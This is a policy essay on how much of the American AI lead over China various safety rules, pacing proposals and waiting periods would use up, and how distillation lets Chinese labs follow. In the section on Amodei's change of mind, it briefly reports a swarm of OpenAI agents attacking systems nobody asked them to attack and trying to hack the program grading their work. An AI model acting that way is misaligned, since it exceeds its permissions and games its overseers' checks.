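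A law binding every American company would let them use the national lead together, which none of them can do alone. In this respect the model supports American regulation even if China doesn't cooperate, as long as the rules delay American companies by no more than their lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry into more companies shifts its resources toward speed. Governments aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election may make choices that don't serve the country's long-term interest.

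Most of the models also leave out copying, which affects how much of its lead a leader loses by slowing down. Deliberate sharing could reduce the danger. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the follower gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is in a middle range.

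Another assumption in these models is that safety work always slows development. Some safety work, such as making AI follow instructions more reliably, probably makes it more useful, and a company would do that work even in a race. The models apply only to safety work that does slow development, such as delaying a release to test for dangerous behavior.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that both sides agree on the danger. If they disagree, one unworried government could start a race that the other thinks is a terrible mistake. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' model the two countries are equally capable, but the United States rates the harm from losing control at 4 and China rates it at 1. China would race whatever the United States did. The United States, expecting this, would race as well, because it values racing at −0.18 and pausing alone at −0.31.

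## How much of its lead would the United States spend by slowing alone?

If China keeps developing AI at full speed, the US lead of about seven months shrinks by a month for every month that American rules delay American researchers. Laws on testing and reporting might take a few days off that lead, while the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 could eventually take off half of it or more.

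### Testing, reporting and SB 53

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the most discussed AI safety bills of 2025, both concern the largest developers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) summarizes their shared requirements in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Each developer has to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how its models should behave, and must not punish employees who report violations of the policy. It also has to test whether its models could hack critical infrastructure, help make biological weapons or cause mass casualties in other ways, and tell the government if they could or if any such event happens during testing.

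To estimate the cost of all this, Alexander starts with two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, which already do similar tests on public models. He puts their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a company because companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs for everything. He adds perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

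He then applies this to America's compute advantage, which he puts at ten to one. If the rules raise training costs by 2%, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's largest (10 ÷ 1.02).

Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which lets us convert his estimate into time. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead, a fractional cost increase of c uses up log(1 + c) ÷ log(10) of that lead.

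| Added cost of training | Compute advantage afterwards | Lead used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 to 1 | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 3.5 to 7 months |

The starting ratio hardly affects the result. If the true advantage is seven to one, a 2% cost reduces it to 6.9 to one. The 2% figure is less certain because it assumes a very large training budget. Tests costing $25 million would add 2.5% to a $1 billion training budget, although the bills Alexander discusses target companies that spend far more.

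More seriously, Alexander measures delay in money. Even a company rich enough to buy more chips can't recover a month spent waiting for an auditor. A rule that held up a training run by a month would use up more of the lead than all the costs in his estimate. Most of the 2025 demands would not cause such a delay, since a company can write reports and run tests while its researchers work on the next model. But a rule could cause one if it applied before training began or before a company used a model internally.

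Alexander also considers what would happen if his cost estimate were too low by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. Compounded, ten rules that each added 10% to training costs would multiply those costs by 2.6 and use up five to ten months of the lead. He accepts that costs on this scale could tip a close race, but argues that anyone worried about them should worry more about sales of advanced chips to China. By one estimate he cites, those sales could cut the American advantage to about two to one.

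### Fifty sets of rules

Opponents of state AI laws worry more about the total burden than about any one bill. If all fifty states passed laws that each added 1% to training costs, the compounded increase would be about 64%. That would reduce a tenfold advantage to about sixfold and use up two and a half to five months of the lead.

This is probably too pessimistic for laws like SB 53, because a company can submit much the same tests and safety policy to every state that requires them. The burden would be much greater if the laws conflicted, for instance if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited. A company might then have to maintain two versions of a model or withdraw from one of the states.

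Rules on using AI may set the United States back more than rules on building it. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as Alexander describes it, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must check every year whether it discriminates. They must also notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks such duties could discourage small organizations from using AI at all, and that this would help China, which is counting on adopting AI faster than the United States. Estimates based on training costs leave out that loss. But while such a law slows adoption, it has little effect on how soon American companies build a more capable model.

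Amodei wants a federal law alongside the state ones, and in most areas he opposes using it to stop states from going further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as calling for "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but sees room for a single national rule on matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. That compromise would address many of the complaints about fifty sets of rules, but developers could still face several different state laws on frontier models.

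### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Pacing slows research on purpose, while ordinary safety rules slow it only as a side effect, if at all. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that someone could support either one and oppose the other. He describes three ways to pace: limiting resources such as compute, requiring models to pass a safety standard before development continues, and limiting how much progress companies may make in a given time.

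Amodei had long doubted that slowing down was possible. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei still argued that autocracies would simply continue if democracies slowed. By September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had changed his mind, partly because AI had begun to accelerate AI research. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

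He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
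3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would make the later steps possible, because a company that slows down wants to know whether its competitors have slowed too. The United States would lose almost none of its lead by taking only the first step, since that step doesn't require a company to slow its research.

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The second step can't provide that much time because it would bind only companies in democracies, whose lead over China is at most nine months by current estimates for released models. The rest of that time would have to come from slowing China too, by agreement or otherwise.

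Altman, who had backed the essay along with Musk, later went somewhat further. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time, so the delay didn't mean it would spend less on development.

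### The White House Accord

The Trump administration responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

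The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
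- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

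The signatories did not agree to any limit on speed, so the accord, like SB 53, should use up very little of the lead. Supporters and opponents of pacing could therefore both sign or praise it. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### A waiting period for new models

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Most existing rules apply later. After following a set procedure,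 the government could block a training run, internal use or a public release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He writes that the term covers activities ranging from what companies have done for years, such as using AI to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, to a model building its successor, and that successor the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He wants to allow the first and prevent the second. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company would not be allowed to use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

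Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment, with a 14-day waiting period. Parekh reports that it is already running inside the company. Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data.

### What the delays add up to

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, used its own model to estimate how much these measures would slow AI progress. The model simulates AI research as a feedback loop, in which better AI systems speed up the work that produces the next ones. Lifland reports results for two milestones. The first is when AI matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

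| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

A waiting period can delay later milestones by more than its own length. Suppose, for example, a new generation of models takes 180 days to build at today's pace, and each generation doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it. Without a waiting period, the second generation takes 90 days, the third 45 and the fourth 22.5.

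The first generation is ready on day 180, but with a 60-day wait, researchers keep working at the old pace until day 240. By then they have done a third of the work on the second generation, and they finish the rest at double speed in another 60 days. The second generation is ready on day 300 instead of day 270, and the same wait then applies to it.

| Generation | No waiting period | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
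|---|---|---|---|
| First | day 180 | day 180 | day 180 |
| Second | day 270 | day 277 | day 300 |
| Third | day 315 | day 329 | day 375 |
| Fourth | day 338 | day 359 | day 420 |

By the fourth generation, the 60-day rule has delayed research by about 82 days, and researchers finish building that generation before the rule lets them use the third. The numbers are invented, and real research doesn't advance in neat generations. But the example shows why a waiting period has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, which is when its supporters most want one.

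The six-week delay to a pretraining run has a much smaller effect. Lifland projects that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay happens once, and Anthropic's researchers can use those weeks to improve other parts of the next model.

All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and some of the assumptions behind them make the rules more effective at slowing development. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress is very unlikely to pass such a law by then because, as Parekh notes, Democrats take control of both houses only that month. Amodei's version also covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements. If that worked, the delay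 would be shorter than projected. For the 14-day rule, Lifland assumes that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised.

### How much of the lead would be left?

The simplest comparison assumes that the rule binds only American companies and that, without it, China would reach each milestone as far behind the United States as it is now. The lead then shrinks by the full projected delay. The next table shows how much of the lead would remain after a 60-to-90-day waiting period if the present lead is four to nine months.

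| Lead today | Lead when AI research is fully automated | Lead when AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | between half a month ahead and a month behind |
| 7 months | 5 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 7 months | 4 to 5.5 months |

A 14-day period that covered every American company would shorten the US lead by about one month by the second milestone. Anthropic's own 14-day period should shorten it by less, because the lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. If OpenAI or Google is two weeks behind Anthropic, the United States can lose no more than two weeks of its lead when Anthropic alone slows down.

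Longer waits lead to longer projected delays, and by the second milestone the delay is somewhat less than twice the length of the wait. If that ratio held for longer periods, a wait of about four months would use up a seven-month lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The agency in Amodei's proposal would therefore need to check the size of the lead before using its power to lengthen the wait.

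A delay wouldn't necessarily leave the United States with a smaller lead than it has today, however. Its advantage in compute, which Parrack considers more important than its lead of a few months in research, should widen the gap as AI takes over more of the research. If the gap at the second milestone would have been 12 months without a rule, a five-month delay would reduce it to seven months, the same as today.

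Parrack adds that companies already lose time by rushing. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it had to notify more than 100 organizations that its agents had misbehaved. If a steadier pace would have avoided a two-month setback, a rule that delayed the company by two months would have caused no net delay. But nobody has shown that a waiting period would have prevented these setbacks. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during training and testing, both of which a company could still do during the wait.

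Parrack argues that the time could also make the lead more secure if companies used it to protect their models and methods from theft. Alexander makes a similar point about SB 53, which requires large developers to report how they protect the trained parameters of unreleased models.

Compute that companies don't use for research is available for other work. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and that China devotes half of its unit to research. An American company could match that and leave the country with 8.5 units for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, compared with China's half unit. Parrack gives this ratio as about 17 to one. If three American companies each matched China's research, it would be 15 to one. The United States could run far more copies of its models than China could, even if the models were no better. But extra copies help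 less in fields where one better model can do what many worse ones can't, which may be true of finding software flaws.

Politicians might also slow the industry much more sharply after a disaster. Alexander compares this to the effect of the September 11 attacks on aviation, and says a rule costing 1% is probably worth it if it halves the chance of a catastrophe in the near future. Leicht expects that, without a better plan, frightened officials would shut down a laboratory or two or ban new model releases. A modest rule adopted early might therefore save more of the lead than it used up, but only if it made a disaster less likely or persuaded politicians that they needed nothing harsher.

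### Is pacing a gift to China?

Four days after Amodei's first essay, UnHerd published a reply titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). The title contains the most common objection, and Leavy endorses Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

Neither of the reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind concerned China. He had come to think the danger was greater, which strengthens the case for slowing down but doesn't reduce how much of its lead the United States would lose by doing so. Anyone who accepted his argument in January that autocracies would carry on regardless could reasonably ask why it no longer persuaded him.

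Amodei answers the objection briefly in Part 2. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the United States has other ways of restraining China, it has to weigh the fear of China against the need for safety, and its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also asks Congress for three bills to tighten export controls. In effect, his plan is still the one he described in 2025, which is to widen the lead and then give up some of it by slowing down.

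The strength of the objection to slowing alone depends on the rule and on the true size of the lead. The objection is weak against SB 53, the accord and Anthropic's 14-day period, which would shorten the lead by between a few days and a month. It is much stronger against a 60-to-90-day period that applied only to American companies, especially if the lead is only four months. Bauschard, who is skeptical of talk about a race, still agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Leicht thinks fear of China will no longer be enough to stop Congress or the president from restraining AI, because the lead is large enough and events are moving so fast.

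### Can companies slow down without a law?

Sacks argued in September that if slowing down is so important, companies could do it themselves. Anthropic's actions partly support his argument. Without a law requiring it, the company now works with embedded evaluators and has imposed a waiting period on itself.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says that AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation is so dangerous that stopping is rational even for one company alone. If one stops, he says, others will find it easier to do the same. He adds that this depends on how great the danger is, and that coordination by industry or by law would be better but might take years. Mowshowitz, who reproduces Irving's remarks in an earlier post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, was not yet convinced, but wrote that recent incidents had made him much less sure of his position.

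The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says the leading American companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, mainly with one another and less so with China. A common rule could ease the pressure between them, but antitrust law stops competitors from freely agreeing to one. Hammond suggests letting them coordinate delays and share safety practices under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows certain agreements between companies with government approval.

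It is also unclear whether companies would keep their word. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, reminding them of their companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta each promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards. Sanders argued that AI had reached that point and that the companies were still racing. OpenAI did invoke its critical threshold for a model called Astra and locked the model down, but Altman still intended to release it soon.

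David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, thinks the companies' interests will always get in the way. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and that a general slowdown might help it stay in front (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Karpf replies that banks listen to those officials because the government can punish a bank severely, and METR has no such power.

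Anthropic's choices suggest how far a company will go without a law. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14. The shorter period may just be a sensible way to start an experiment. It is also about what one would expect from a company that loses ground to OpenAI and Google with every extra day it waits.

### Is the lead long enough to make AI safe?

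Lifland objects that Amodei's plan is too mild to work, which is nearly the opposite of Leavy's complaint. Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small", and says little in Part 2 about international coordination. Lifland takes this to mean Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland believes learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, even if AI does much of the research, and no American lead is anywhere near that long.

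On this view, the United States could use up its whole lead and still not be safe. Lifland would start with an immediate pause in AI research and development, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. American companies would start again only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

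People disagree about how much an extra month would improve safety. Amodei argues that it would help far more now than in 2023, when people first called for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, would use the time to build up independent auditing, better understand what happens inside models, and put large numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. He also puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, so he is not counting on a few months to solve the problem.

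A waiting period could be worthwhile even if Lifland is right about the years. It would give evaluators two or three months to find out what a new model does before that model helps build the next one, and a dangerous result might persuade governments to go further. Lifland supports the idea for similar reasons and wants the period to last longer than 90 days. But each extra month strengthens the objection about China if the rule binds only one of the two countries.

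## Does slowing the leader also slow the follower?

Slowing American AI companies may also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and research. The objection to a unilateral US slowdown assumes instead that Chinese companies would continue at full speed. If they depended completely on American progress, the United States could slow frontier AI development worldwide by itself and keep its lead.

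An analysis from September 2026 compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who has to slow down if the boat does. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, credits the Press Trust of India, a news agency, for some of its material, but doesn't say who wrote the analysis or first published it. The article also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who says China relies on distillation because it has only about a tenth of America's computing power.

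Earlier that summer, *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, had pointed out a tension between two popular beliefs. Many people think China would overtake a cautious America, and some of them also think Chinese companies progress mainly by copying American models. But a company that only copies can keep up with the leader, not pass it. *America First* describes this argument as speculative and suggests measuring how much of each Chinese release comes from the public abilities of American models.

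### Research, people and theft

Many of the ideas behind today's models came from Google and OpenAI, including the Transformer, the design most language models use. The leading companies now keep more of their methods secret, but competitors can reconstruct a good deal from what they publish. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

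Competitors also benefit from just knowing that something can work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess. No security rule can prevent this spillover, because the product itself shows competitors what is possible. A slower leader would produce fewer such demonstrations.

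Copying has limits, however. A company that understood a new American model perfectly on the day it came out would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing meanwhile. Zhipu and MiniMax also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They wouldn't need so many experiments if they could learn most of what they needed by copying.

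Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but much of this movement benefits the United States. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete*, from the early days of ChatGPT, cites the analyst Paul Scharre's statement that over half of China's best AI undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and that over 90% of those who took a PhD there stayed. Those figures are old, but DeepSeek's success doesn't seem to have depended on people returning from America. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the company's founder studied at Zhejiang University and deliberately hired researchers trained in China.

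Theft is the hardest route to measure. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) describes hacking as one of many ways China acquires American technology, along with buying data from brokers. City Journal's *On AI, More Understanding, Less Regulation* mentions a case involving infrastructure rather than a trained model, in which prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing the "building blocks" of Google's AI data centers.

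A stolen frontier model could help China more than all the research published in the past year. If China had the compute to run it, China would immediately match that model's abilities. The stolen model would also stay close to the frontier for longer if American companies had slowed down, so a country that plans to slow down has more reason to protect its models.

### How much does distillation help?

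Distillation is the spillover with the best evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, according to Just Security.

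One detail in Anthropic's account supports the comparison with a water skier. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So at least one Chinese developer was following the American frontier almost day by day.

But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the Chinese models improved. In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been twice that, 12 to 18 months, without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

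Epoch AI reaches a compatible answer using a different method. It guesses that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. If "several" means three, and tenfold compute is worth one to two years, as Scott Alexander assumes, then distillation is worth roughly six to 11 months. Both estimates are very rough. Anthropic also benefits from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

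Distillation also works less well when the student model is small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's outputs scored 62%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%. The follower therefore still needs enough compute to train and run a large model of its own.

People who train models for a living tend to estimate a smaller effect from distillation than Anthropic does. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert explains that companies mostly use another model's answers early in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. Those answers give the new model a starting point for reasoning. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and learns from its own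 successes and failures. Distillation matters less now that companies have expanded reinforcement learning.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees, and points out that DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed a model can learn to reason without examples from a stronger one, though less efficiently. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same if they lost access to Claude and GPT. Beren thinks they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble. Zyphra, where Beren works, also trains on other models' outputs.

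The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell from outside how much a follower depends on the leader. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American companies. The White House's science adviser named Anthropic's Fable 5 as the source of the data but published no proof, according to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Moonshot replied that K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, which was too little time to train such a model. Lambert also doubts that Fable 5 contributed. None of this rules out help from older models, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, sometimes referred to itself as Claude.

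A better test began in the autumn, when American companies tightened their defenses. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to flagship models at DeepSeek and at Zhipu, whose next release is GLM-5.5. But Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers at about the same time, which makes the effect of losing distillation hard to measure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. That forecast is about compute, so it doesn't show what losing distillation alone would do.

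Chhabra's estimate therefore looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate. Distillation has probably shortened the American lead by some months, but if Chinese developers could no longer distill American models, they would make up part of the loss in other ways.

### What America learns from China

Chinese developers also produce ideas that others copy. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points to DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and sparse attention, which reduce the memory and computation a model needs for long texts. Outside researchers praised Moonshot's Kimi K3 for similar innovations. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, attributed them to a shortage of compute that "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," as quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into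 Fable-level territory* (2026).

Open-weight models once spread knowledge mainly from America to the rest of the world. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* traces their popularity to Meta's release of Llama in 2023. OpenAI and Google still publish some open-weight models but keep their best systems closed, while Chinese companies give away some of their strongest models, so American companies now get more of the benefit. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after developers found Kimi's name in the software. The base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling.

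These examples make it hard to believe that China would stop if America did. They also mean the United States would not be helpless if China overtook it, since American companies could learn from Chinese models, at least while China kept publishing them.

### A simple model of catching up

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on China's ability to make progress by itself. Suppose the leader's capability grows at speed g and the follower's grows at a + k × (capability gap). The term a is the speed the follower could manage if it learned nothing from the leader, and k measures how quickly it absorbs what the leader already knows. One unit of capability is what the leader gains in a year at full speed, so g is 1 at full speed and 0.5 at half speed.

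The gap changes at a rate of g − a − k × gap, so it settles at (g − a)/k, where that rate is zero. Dividing this distance by the leader's speed, g, gives a lead of (1 − a/g)/k years.

The table uses a = 0.4. The values are illustrative, not estimated, but they give a starting lead close to the real one.

| Leader's speed (g) | Rate of learning from the leader (k) | Gap in capability, in months of full-speed progress | Lead in calendar months |
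|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 7.2 | 14.4 |

If the leader halves its speed, the follower eventually slows to half speed too, even without a treaty. But the lead falls from 7.2 months to 2.4. Also halving k raises the lead to 4.8 months, and cutting k to a third of its original value restores all 7.2. Even then, the gap in capability is only half what it was, because the leader now advances half as far in 7.2 months. To keep the original gap in capability, the leader would have to cut k to a sixth of its original value.

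The water skier is the special case where a is zero. The lead is then 1/k years however slowly the leader goes, and the follower can never overtake. If the follower can make some progress alone, the leader has to stay above a minimum speed to keep its lead. In this example the minimum is 40% of full speed, however well the leader guards its secrets.

The follower also takes time to slow down, because slowing the leader affects it only as the gap closes. With k at 1, a follower whose leader drops to half speed still makes 9.8 months of normal progress in the first year. That shrinks the gap from 7.2 months to 3.4, compared with 1.2 if the follower had kept going at full speed. If the leader also blocks spillovers on the day it slows down, cutting k to a third, the follower slows immediately. It then makes only about seven months of progress in the first year, and the gap is still 6.2 months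 at the end of it.

In this model, a leader that stopped completely would keep its lead for about 11 months, instead of 7.2 months. This is what scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped is also a forward-looking gap.

If Chhabra is right that the lead would double without distillation, then distillation accounts for half of k in the model. By ending distillation completely, the United States could run at 70% of full speed and keep the same gap in capability. This assumes that the defenses against distillation work perfectly and that China finds no substitute.

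### Rules that would reduce spillovers

A safety law doesn't automatically limit what China can learn. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would reduce g and leave k almost unchanged. A limit on releasing dangerous models would mainly reduce k, because Chinese developers can distill only from models they can access, while American research could continue privately. That would protect the lead without making the research slower or safer. The United States would need both kinds of rules to slow both countries and still keep most of its lead.

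Release limits have already had some effect. While Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, Chinese developers went about two months without a public model of that class to train on. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that such restrictions will be a temporary setback and will hurt independent companies like Moonshot most. Large firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

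These limits also hurt customers and allies. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. Companies in allied countries lost access too. If that happens often, foreign customers will have good reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model, which no government can switch off once they have downloaded it.

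Security standards have fewer drawbacks. On RAND's scale for security at AI companies, as City Journal summarizes it, level 3 should stop cybercriminals, level 4 North Korea, and level 5 China. Google DeepMind had rated itself below level 3. Raising companies to level 5 would cost money and probably slow their researchers by making it harder to share work and access models. But it would take nothing from customers or academics, and it would protect the public from criminals and help keep the US lead over China. Congress could require it without agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

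Checks on customers involve a more awkward trade-off. Anthropic tightened verification in its programs for students, security researchers and start-ups because, it says, distillers exploited those programs most often. But these users are also the least able to cope with delays and paperwork. The checks also have to be very good. By July, five months after reporting 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week.

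Washington has mostly supported the companies' own defenses. On April 23, 2026, the White House issued a memorandum against "adversarial distillation", promising to share information with companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that by mid-October the government had not used its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, against any Chinese developer for distillation. By late November, however, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a joint clampdown by the government and American companies.

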